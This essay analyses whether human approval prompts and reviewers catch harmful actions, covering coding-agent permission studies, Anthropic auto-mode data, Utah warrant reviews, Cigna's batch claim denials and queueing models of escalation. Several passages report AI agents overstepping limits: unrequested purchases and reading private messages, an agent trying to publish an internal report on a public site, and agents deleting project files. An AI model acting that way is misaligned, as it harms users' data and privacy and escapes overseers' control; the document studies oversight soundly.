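The programmer Simon Willison nevertheless accepted, on his weblog in August 2026, that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that auto mode had missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the separate claim that it defeats attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

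### A test with a very different result

The closest thing to an independent test found a much higher detection rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

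Bad requests made up 39% of those shown to this group, but less than 2% of those shown to a tester in Anthropic's study who saw one dangerous command after 50 ordinary prompts. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this difference alone would produce a large gap in results. Yan's participants also read descriptions in plain English and had only 18 requests to answer, spending about eight seconds on each. But many of the bad requests were only mildly bad. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might have welcomed.

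In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten requests to the participant. Seven of those ten were overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw every request. Removing harmless requests therefore brought no visible gain in a setting where bad ones were already common, but the groups of 34 and 44 people were too small to rule out a gain.

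A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. The group blocked only 40% of overreaching actions, including those stopped by their "never" rules. It seems that people who tell an agent to consult them may still approve most of what it proposes.

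### What developers say about their own projects

Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about their own work. Of those who answered, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so for requests they didn't expect. A developer who approves every test run but checks deletions carefully would have a very high approval rate and might still catch most of what matters. But these answers are self-reported, and a selective reader would still miss a harmful command that looks like a test run.

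In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely as the rest to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so a thorough code review later may not find the damage.

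Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

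Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky kinds of action without examining them. The survey can't show whether diffs help people notice problems or whether cautious people are more likely to read them.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The company doesn't explain the rise, and an approval rate alone proves little, because most of the requests are harmless. Comparing these requests with the plans Claude Code can write before starting a task is more informative. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single requests.

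A plan is easier to judge than a command because the developer can compare it with what they asked for, whereas judging `python3 setup.py` means opening another file. Rejecting a plan also wastes less work, since the agent hasn't started. Plans arrive less often than commands, so each is more likely to get the developer's full attention.

Developers' reasons for interrupting agents also suggest that they review most actively when judging whether the agent is doing the right job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan lets developers judge the whole approach directly, whereas a permission prompt covers one step and gives them no separate way to object to the approach.

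The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch harmful plans. People reject plans because they prefer a different design or have remembered something they forgot to mention, and few of those plans would have caused harm. Because so many plans need changes, users also have good reason to read the next one. Still, the figure shows that Claude Code users don't approve everything, which is evidence that laziness alone doesn't explain the 97%. It also suggests that reviewers should, where possible, judge a whole piece of work instead of each command in it.

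Some dangerous actions would never appear in a plan. Anthropic describes a case at the company where an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A plan to upload the report would have looked fine, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed.

### Serious harm in real sessions

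Anthropic also tried to compare the harm in real sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

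Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. People presumably approved some of this harm when prompted, so this is the most direct evidence that approval gates fail in ordinary use. It is much weaker than the experiment as a comparison between human and automated review.

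Users chose their own mode, so auto mode could look safer because people gave it safer work. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, and developers who follow that advice will do this riskier work in manual mode. Session length might bias the comparison the other way, since an agent that runs for hours without stopping has more chances to do damage.

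The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which caused serious harm, and the safety system flagged all 20. If it flagged 320 manual sessions and 830 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the real counts, so readers can't rule this out.

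"Manual approval" also doesn't mean that a person saw every command. Broad allow-rules are common, so many commands in manual sessions would have run without a prompt, whereas auto mode doesn't apply the broadest of those rules. The 6.3% figure is therefore a measure of manual mode as people configure it, which makes it useful for choosing a default setting but less useful for judging how well people review the requests they see. Finally, a model judged both the severity and what the user had asked for, and the post doesn't report how often human graders agreed with the model.

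### Reports of lost files

Zhong and colleagues, who first posted their study in April 2026, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. The reports cover 13 products over about two years. In total, 158 reports describe harm that happened, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had yet shown to be harmful. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

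Most reports had several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 and failures in the surrounding software to 218. Problems with user review contributed to 105, or 36%. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the permission prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision (six reports involved both).

In the larger group, no review took place. Zhong and colleagues blame the volume of prompts, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Their categories don't include a user who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading, perhaps because few people would admit to that in a public complaint. The study therefore offers more evidence about people switching review off than about people doing it badly. It can't show how often either leads to damage, because nobody files a report when a prompt works.

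Of the reports that make clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% describe a permanent loss of some or all of it. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

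## Caseload, targets and the effort of saying no

Developers who tire of permission prompts can switch them off, but judges who review search warrants and doctors who sign an insurer's refusals can't skip cases, because the law or their employer requires a person's signature on each one. They can still spend less time on each case. How much less depends partly on how many cases arrive and partly on which answer takes less work.

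### Dividing the hours by the cases

A reviewer with *H* minutes and *N* cases can give each case an average of at most *H*/*N* minutes. If a case runs to *W* words and the reviewer reads *s* words a minute, reading it takes *W*/*s* minutes. When the first figure is smaller than the second, some cases must go unread or half-read:

**share of cases read in full ≤ (*H*/*N*) ÷ (*W*/*s*)**

Suppose a reviewer has six hours for 600 requests of 250 words each, or 36 seconds per request. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so reading a request takes about 63 seconds, and the reviewer can read at most 57% of them. If the reviewer can recognise a harmful request only by reading it through, and nothing marks it out beforehand, they can't expect to catch more than 57% of the harmful requests.

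Even a rested and suspicious reviewer faces this limit, and the organisation can lift it only by sending fewer or shorter cases or by hiring more reviewers. The real limit is lower, because the calculation leaves out time for thinking and the queues that form when cases arrive in bunches.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

In the United States, police usually need a judge's permission, called a warrant, to search a home. The officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge, a highly trained reviewer, decides whether it shows "probable cause" to expect evidence of a crime. In Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), the law professor Dane Thorley says the judge should catch problems such as an address that doesn't exist or a second building that the officer hasn't justified searching.

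Utah's electronic warrant system records, to the second, when a judge opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to analyse 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Excluding those that officers withdrew, judges approved over 93% at the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within 60 seconds of opening it.

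Whether three minutes is too short depends on how much there was to read. The researchers counted the words in the approved affidavits, then subtracted the form's standard wording, then used a language model to pick out the facts of the case. The reading times below are based on the median length from each count. The slower reading speed is the adult average, and the faster is the fastest the researchers considered.

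| Part of the affidavit | Median length | Time at 238 words a minute | Time at 650 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 979 words | 4:07 | 1:30 |
| Without standard wording | 791 words | 3:19 | 1:13 |
| Facts only | 465 words | 1:57 | 0:43 |

The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. At an ordinary reading pace, a judge could not finish a typical affidavit in that time, but could read the facts and think about them for most of a minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That is probably right, but skimming an officer's list of qualifications matters less than skimming the evidence.

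The fastest reviews are harder to defend. The researchers looked separately at 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as the others, with a median of 438 words of facts, and the median review took 43 seconds. That works out to about 610 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people can scan a text for particular words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

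Judges who saw early results pointed out that many applications are simple or repetitive. Drunk-driving warrants, for example, authorise a blood test and often differ only in names, dates and places. Excluding them raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, and counting only first submissions added three seconds. When the researchers dropped every affidavit that closely resembled another, the median fell slightly, to 2 minutes 38 seconds, because those affidavits tended to be longer.

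I am less persuaded by another of their results, that the length of an affidavit had almost no correlation with the time the judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo takes this as a sign of "perfunctory reading". But the recorded time includes any break a judge takes with the affidavit open, and the longest approval in the analysis lasted 43 hours. A few such cases can hide a real relationship. When the researchers adjusted for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of warrant, every 600 extra words was associated with about one extra minute of review. That is a fast reading pace, but it suggests that judges do spend longer on longer affidavits.

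The running clock doesn't weaken the finding about very short reviews, since it can only make a review look longer than it was. A clock that restarted would be a more serious problem because it could make a review look shorter. Some judges said the software had thrown them out mid-review. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no sign that this had reset the clock, but they concede that the data they received probably wouldn't have shown it.

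The Utah judiciary rejected the study's conclusions in April 2026, in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary said it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested. According to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

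The published statement doesn't specify the inaccuracies, so outsiders can't assess them. But the 12-minute figure is compatible with the study. If nine reviews take three minutes and a tenth takes 93, the median is three minutes and the average is 12. The study's average was almost 23 minutes before the researchers removed 17 extreme cases, and nine minutes after. The median is more useful for judging how much scrutiny an ordinary application gets, because one long review raises the average without adding scrutiny to the other applications.

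None of this shows how many warrants the judges should have refused. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved applications, expecting most to be justified, and found several with thin grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two people, without explaining how DNA would help. Another warrant, from the group of very fast approvals, let police seize "a rose gold iPhone" without identifying its owner. The judge had spent 39 seconds on it. The researchers think that error was probably harmless, but almost anyone who read the finished warrant would have noticed it.

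Judging by the differences within Utah, caseload doesn't explain the speed very well. Judges in the Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, handled about 15 applications a day between them. The rural Seventh District had about two every three days, so the judge on duty could have spent half an hour on each and averaged only 20 minutes a day on them. Yet the median approval time was around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both districts. Judges on duty also handle arrest warrants, bail and protective orders, and the rural ones may have been busy with other cases. Even so, a more than twentyfold difference in applications ought to have had some effect on the time spent on each. Perhaps most applications need only three minutes. Judges may also settle into a habit of approving quickly, whether or not they are short of time.

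### Why refusing is more work

In Utah's system, a judge who approves an application sends back a warrant that the software has mostly filled in, while a judge who refuses has to give a reason. The median refusal took 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as the median approval.

Judges took longer to refuse applications than to approve them, even though a single missing element is enough to refuse and a judge who approves should have checked every element. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges start out expecting to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. The refused applications may also have been longer or more complicated, but the researchers could not obtain their text to find out.

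A refused case also often comes back. About 10% of applications failed at the first attempt, either because the judge refused them or because the officer withdrew them, and roughly seven in ten of those later succeeded. This is partly a good result, since officers may have corrected real faults, but the judge or a colleague had to do a second review.

Police officers also learn which judges refuse applications. Several told the researchers they had held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If officers take their weakest applications to the most lenient judges, a few strict judges will improve the system less than their refusal rates suggest.

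Approving a bad warrant application seldom causes the judge any trouble. The person whose home the police want to search has no lawyer present, and judges rarely hear whether the search found anything. A defendant can later ask a court to exclude the evidence, but in an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, requests to exclude physical evidence succeeded in only 0.69% of cases.

A small calculation shows how these incentives affect the decision to read. Let *e* be the effort of reading a case, *a* the extra effort of refusing it and dealing with the dispute, and *b* the average trouble that approving a bad case brings the reviewer. Someone who approves everything unread can expect trouble of *p* × *b* per case, where *p* is the base rate. Someone who reads every case and refuses the bad ones spends *e* + *p* × *a*. Reading is therefore in the reviewer's own interest only if:

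***e* < *p* × (*b* − *a*)**

Suppose one case in 100 is bad and a refusal takes ten extra minutes. Approving a bad case has a one-in-ten chance of causing the reviewer five hours of trouble, which averages 30 minutes. Refusing a bad case therefore saves the reviewer 20 minutes on average, so reading saves time only if it takes less than 0.01 × 20 minutes, or 12 seconds, per case. If refusing takes more than 30 minutes, reading never saves time, and a selfish reviewer would approve even a bad case they happened to notice.

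This formula leaves out the loss to everyone else, which affects the reviewer's calculation only if some of it comes back to them as blame. Most reviewers care about doing the job properly, which in effect raises *b*. A daily target for completed cases works against this, because it adds a penalty to every minute spent reading.

Some groups in Utah proposed making approval more work by having judges explain in writing why they had signed a warrant (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). That would reduce the advantage of approving, although a judge in a hurry could paste in the same explanation every time.

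### When the easy answer is no

At the US health insurer Cigna, refusing certain claims was easier than approving them. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", the system Cigna used to handle these claims. Software compares the test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the software marks the claim for refusal as medically unnecessary, and a company doctor signs the refusal. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without opening the patient's file. One of the doctors said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

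According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, which is roughly 30 doctors working full time for those two months. Even a rested, attentive doctor could have handled that workload only by not reading the files.

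Cigna had a financial reason to set the system up this way. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the claims were for about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them without review. The new system made refusing them cheap too. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

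Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few refusals were likely to create extra work. The doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Debby Day, who reviewed claims at Cigna for 15 years, said her managers pressed her to work faster because she cleared fewer cases than her colleagues. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers", she said in a later ProPublica story summarised by Newser. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and denied that its policies encourage refusals.

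Cigna called the original investigation "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX exists to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was incorrect to claim that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It pointed out that patients had already received the care before it reviewed the claims. Alan Muney, the doctor who designed the system, confirmed that nobody reviewed these claims individually. In his view, the list only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

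If Muney is right about the list, a careful doctor would have refused most of the same claims. The investigation describes one wrong refusal but doesn't establish how many there were. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. A doctor who opened the file at the start might have seen the problem, which could not be seen from a mismatch of codes alone.

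Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, and the case is still undecided. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge let the lawsuit proceed but dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits. The judge allowed them to amend those claims. The judge also dismissed three plaintiffs' claims under California's unfair competition law but let the other three plaintiffs' claims under that law stand. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

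By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they and Cigna asked the court for more time to question witnesses and to argue whether the case can cover a larger group of patients. The court has therefore not yet ruled on whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a proper review.

### What happens when reviewers get less time

Researchers can't use the records from Utah and Cigna to separate the effect of review time from other differences between reviewers. They need a case in which somebody changes the review time while the work stays much the same.

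Examiners at the US patent office decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, and the office expects them to finish a certain number of applications in the hours they work. Each promotion raises that number. Examiners get about 19 hours per application on average, but those in the top grade get roughly half as long as those near the bottom. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after a promotion. This avoided the problem that examiners with different workloads may also differ in other ways.

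After promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The extra patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that examiners had not merely stopped refusing good applications. The main rival explanation is that examiners may become quicker and more confident with experience, but experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops on the day of the promotion. Greater independence from supervisors is also unlikely to explain the entire effect, because it comes with promotions to the senior grades, and Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners through a series of promotions that included junior ones.

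Patent examiners face incentives similar to those of the Utah judges. American law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the office can show why not, so an examiner who wants to refuse has to find the earlier inventions and write the argument. The applicant can then amend the application and argue back. Granting the patent ends the matter and counts towards the target. These incentives affect examiners even though they have many hours for each case, because nineteen hours is ample time to read an application but not to search everything invented in a field.

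Courts offer similar evidence. After the attacks of September 2001, a change in deportation policy sent a wave of immigration appeals to some federal appeals courts. As de Figueiredo and colleagues report, Bert Huang found in 2011 that these courts then found fault with fewer trial court rulings in ordinary civil cases unrelated to immigration. There is no obvious reason for those rulings to have improved just then, so it seems more likely that overworked judges let more of them stand.

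The evidence on deadlines is less consistent. In a 2020 study, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges facing a reporting deadline decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes. Jonathan Petkun also found that the deadline sped judges up, but his results on mistakes were mixed. Deadlines may do less harm when a judge has merely been putting off a case that needs little further work.

### Officials who almost never disagree

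Officials rarely depart from the scores that software gives people, though governments that use such software often stress that an official makes the final decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz. Its explanations include lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

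Prison staff in Catalonia, Spain, use a system called RisCanvi to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and the estimates influence decisions about leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm 3.2% of the time. An official who lowers a prisoner's risk level takes a personal risk, because if the prisoner commits another crime, that official is much more likely to be questioned than one who left the score alone.

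The natural reply is that the officials may have agreed because the scores were right. Low override rates can't settle this by themselves. If *p* is now the share of scores that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong scores that officials change and *f* the share of correct scores they change by mistake, then:

**override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f***

An override rate of 3.2% could mean that 3.2% of scores are wrong and officials catch every error, or that 16% are wrong and officials catch only a fifth of the errors, assuming they never change a correct score. The 98% approval rate for Utah's warrants is ambiguous in the same way, since police who know what judges require will mostly submit applications that meet the standard.

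Still, officials can't correct more scores than they change, so *d* can't exceed the override rate divided by *p*. At a hypothetical error rate of 10%, the Polish staff, who changed fewer than 1% of classifications, would have caught less than a tenth of the errors, and the Catalan staff less than a third. The real error rates would be hard to measure, because nobody can observe the "correct" group for an unemployed person, and a prisoner who doesn't reoffend may still have been a high risk.

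Override rates can also miss some of officials' influence. In both systems, staff supply some of the information the algorithm uses. A job centre clerk who wanted a different result could record an answer differently, and the system would produce that result without recording an override.

### Twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that more work per reviewer need not mean worse results. The study followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with the help of AI. The number of code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

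If review had collapsed, at least some of the damage would likely have shown up as reverted changes. Unlike warrants, software is also protected by automated tests, which catch many faults before or after a person looks, and by users, who tend to complain within days when a feature breaks. The earlier reviews may have been more thorough than necessary, or tests may already have been catching most of the faults.

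But each developer now makes twice as many changes, so a steady reversion rate means twice as many reverted changes per developer. The rate also depends on both how many changes are bad and how many of the bad ones somebody notices and reverts. Suppose that 4% of changes used to be bad and the company reverted half of them. If 8% are now bad and it reverts a quarter, the reversion rate is still 2%, but the bad changes left in the product have risen from 2% to 6% of all changes.

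Developers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, especially once other code depends on it. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and nobody has a reason to revert code that works but is hard to understand. Reverting is also a way of saying no. Somebody has to find which change caused the problem, justify removing it and perhaps argue with its author. A developer told to double their output has less time for that too.

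## How the cost of an extra escalation rises with the queue

Even when a reviewer has enough hours for every case, cases can wait a long time because they arrive at irregular intervals. Several may come within a few minutes, and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to handle them. The busier the reviewer, the longer such a cluster takes to clear, and each further case delays the ones behind it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of that delay.

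### One reviewer, one queue

Suppose cases reach a single reviewer at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can finish μ an hour. The ratio λ/μ is the *utilisation*. Let *T* be the average time from a case's arrival to its decision. Since λ cases arrive each hour and each stays for *T* hours, there are on average λ*T* cases in the system. A new case therefore finds λ*T* others ahead of it, including the one under review. The reviewer needs an average of 1/μ hours for each of those and for the new case itself, so:

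***T* = (λ*T* + 1)/μ, which gives *T* = 1/(μ − λ)**

If μ is 20, a review takes three minutes on average. When 10 cases arrive an hour, the average case gets its decision after six minutes. When 19 arrive, it takes an hour. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) uses the same formula for papers awaiting peer review at a journal.

Together, the cases spend λ*T* = λ/(μ − λ) hours in the system for every hour that passes. Differentiating this with respect to λ gives the amount that one more case per hour adds:

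**μ/(μ − λ)² = 1/(μ − λ) + λ/(μ − λ)²**

The first term on the right is the extra case's own time in the system, and the second is the delay it causes for all the others. For a reviewer who can finish 20 cases an hour, the figures in hours are:

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | The case's own time | Delay for others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 75% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
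| 18 | 90% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 | 19 | 20 |

A three-minute review can add a total of 19 hours of waiting to other cases. When 19 cases arrive an hour, a new case finds an average of 19 others in the system, bringing the total to 20. The reviewer finishes 20 cases an hour, only one more than arrive, so clearing the queue takes about 20 hours. Some 380 cases arrive in that time, and each waits an average of three minutes longer because of the extra one. The extra case's own record would show only an hour between arrival and decision.

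*Regulation of a single-server queue* (2020) measures this effect as the waiting time that everyone else would save if one customer withdrew. Customers ignore this delay to others when they decide whether to join a queue, an observation that *Minimizing the externalities variance* (2023) traces to classical work. One remedy is to charge them a toll. AI agents that ask for approval and managers who add new categories of cases to the review list normally pay no such toll.

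The delay can cancel the value of a good review. In the earlier invented example, a careful reviewer who spent a minute on each request, or 60 an hour, produced a net value of $6.50 per request. When requests arrive at 57 an hour, one more adds 60/(60 − 57)², or about 6.7 hours of waiting. If an idle agent costs $1 an hour, that waiting costs about $6.70, slightly more than the review is worth.

The *shadow price of attention* is the delay that one more unit of reviewer time spent on a case adds to the other waiting cases. For the reviewer in the table, one more minute on a typical case adds a total of two minutes to the other cases' waits at 10 cases an hour, 90 minutes at 18 and 380 minutes at 19. Careful reading therefore delays other cases much more as the reviewer gets busier, but the reviewer's wage stays the same and doesn't reflect this.

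### Uneven cases, bursts and deadlines

The simple formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody withdraws a waiting case, and that the reviewer works at the same pace all day. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the early 1930s, drops the assumption about review times. If ρ is the utilisation and *c*² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average, then:

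**average wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time**

Suppose utilisation is 90% and the average review takes three minutes. If every review takes exactly three minutes, the average wait is 13.5 minutes. In the simple model, *c*² is 1 and the average wait is 27 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 21, the average review still takes three minutes, but the average wait is 67.5 minutes. The long reviews take up 70% of the reviewer's working time, so a new case is likely to arrive during one, and about six cases arrive during each one.

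AI assistance can make cases more uneven in this way. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives an example in which an unaided person takes an hour on average to do a task, and tasks vary little in length. With an AI draft, the person needs only half an hour for review, but 15% of drafts contain a missed error that later takes more than two hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but if a task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. The drafts shorten the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, because an unaided worker is then so busy that the saving in average time matters more than the unevenness.

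Bursts of arrivals have a similar effect. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, which works best near full load, replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a measure of how irregularly cases arrive. Several reviewers who share a queue handle bursts more easily than one reviewer, but they too fall further and further behind if cases arrive faster than the group can finish them.

These assumptions often fail in real review teams, so Facebook built a simulator instead of relying on formulas. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues explain in *QUEST* (2021) that arrivals and staffing at the company change over time, that reviewers pass some cases between queues, and that the harm a post does depends on how many people see it while it waits. One of their simulations moved a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas, who had 1,660 hours available. Their workload rose from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, which raised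 utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

That is a sevenfold increase in delay from 3% more work. The simple formula predicts about an eightfold increase, which is close for a model that leaves out so much. But the agreement may be partly luck, because the values on the paper's graphs are disguised to protect company information and these numbers may have been altered too.

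The average time also doesn't show how many cases miss a deadline. In the simple queue, if the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, the chance that a case takes longer than *t* hours is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*). For the reviewer who can finish 20 an hour, the chance that a case takes more than half an hour is 0.7% at 10 cases an hour, 37% at 18 and 61% at 19. If a payment settles after half an hour unless someone stops it, many refusals at the two higher rates will come too late, even though the reviewer can finish more cases an hour than arrive on average.

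*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, therefore requires every escalation rule to specify how long the action stays reversible. If no answer comes back from the queue in that time, the system refuses by default. SARC calls escalation without such a limit "deferred autonomy". Refusing by default prevents the harm, but it also blocks harmless actions that nobody had time to review.

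### Comparing one error with the whole queue

Methods for deciding when software should hand a case to a person often treat the person's time as having a fixed price. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, replace the fixed price with one that depends on the queue. In their model, software gives each task a risk score, and a controller either lets the software decide or sends the task to a team of reviewers. Let *V*(*q*) be the lowest expected cost from now on, counting errors, review fees and delay, when *q* tasks are in the system. Sending one more task raises this cost by *V*(*q* + 1) − *V*(*q*), which they call the shadow price of capacity. The best rule is to escalate when:

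**expected cost of an automated error ≥ review fee + *V*(*q* + 1) − *V*(*q*)**

The shadow price is easy to calculate for the simple queue if arrivals don't respond to the backlog. An extra case leaves the system with one more case than it would otherwise have had until the reviewer next runs out of work. If *q* cases are already there, that takes an average of (*q* + 1)/(μ − λ) hours. With λ = 18 and μ = 20 cases an hour, the shadow price is half an hour of waiting when the reviewer is free, five hours with nine cases in the system and 10.5 hours with 20. The average number in the system is nine, so the average shadow price is five hours, as in the table.

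If an hour of waiting costs $1 and a review costs $1, the controller should escalate cases with an expected loss of $1.50 or more when the reviewer is free. With 20 cases in the system, that threshold rises to $11.50. Under this rule, the same case could correctly go to a person in the morning and to the software in the afternoon if the queue has grown.

The rule is less clear when the software starts making more mistakes, which Wang and Rachev call "reliability drift". Each automated decision becomes riskier, which favours escalation. But the controller can expect many more escalations soon, which raises the shadow price and favours saving the reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev prove that the controller should escalate more during drift if the first effect always outweighs the second. Their simulation doesn't clearly meet that condition, because drift makes automating the safest tasks only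 slightly riskier.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies deferral to a congested review team. On a social media platform, a harmful post can stay online and do damage while it waits for review. In one example, taking each time period as one minute, a post arrives every minute and the team needs two minutes to review it. Sending no posts to review leaves every error in place, and sending all of them prevents at most a third of the loss, because the queue grows until most posts have lost their audience before anyone checks them. An ideal team that reviewed half the posts as soon as they arrived would prevent half the loss.

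Their rule compares the expected harm of leaving a post unreviewed with the number of similar posts already waiting, and sends the post for review only if the harm is large enough. They tested it in a simulation where staffing regularly dropped from nine reviewers to two. The rule came close to an idealised benchmark. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to expected arrivals and staffing.

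*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) is about a language model that can pass doubtful answers to an expert. If the expert finishes at most one review per round, the waiting cost of clearing a backlog of *b* answers is proportional to *b*(*b* + 1). Doubling the backlog from 10 to 20 therefore nearly quadruples the cost.

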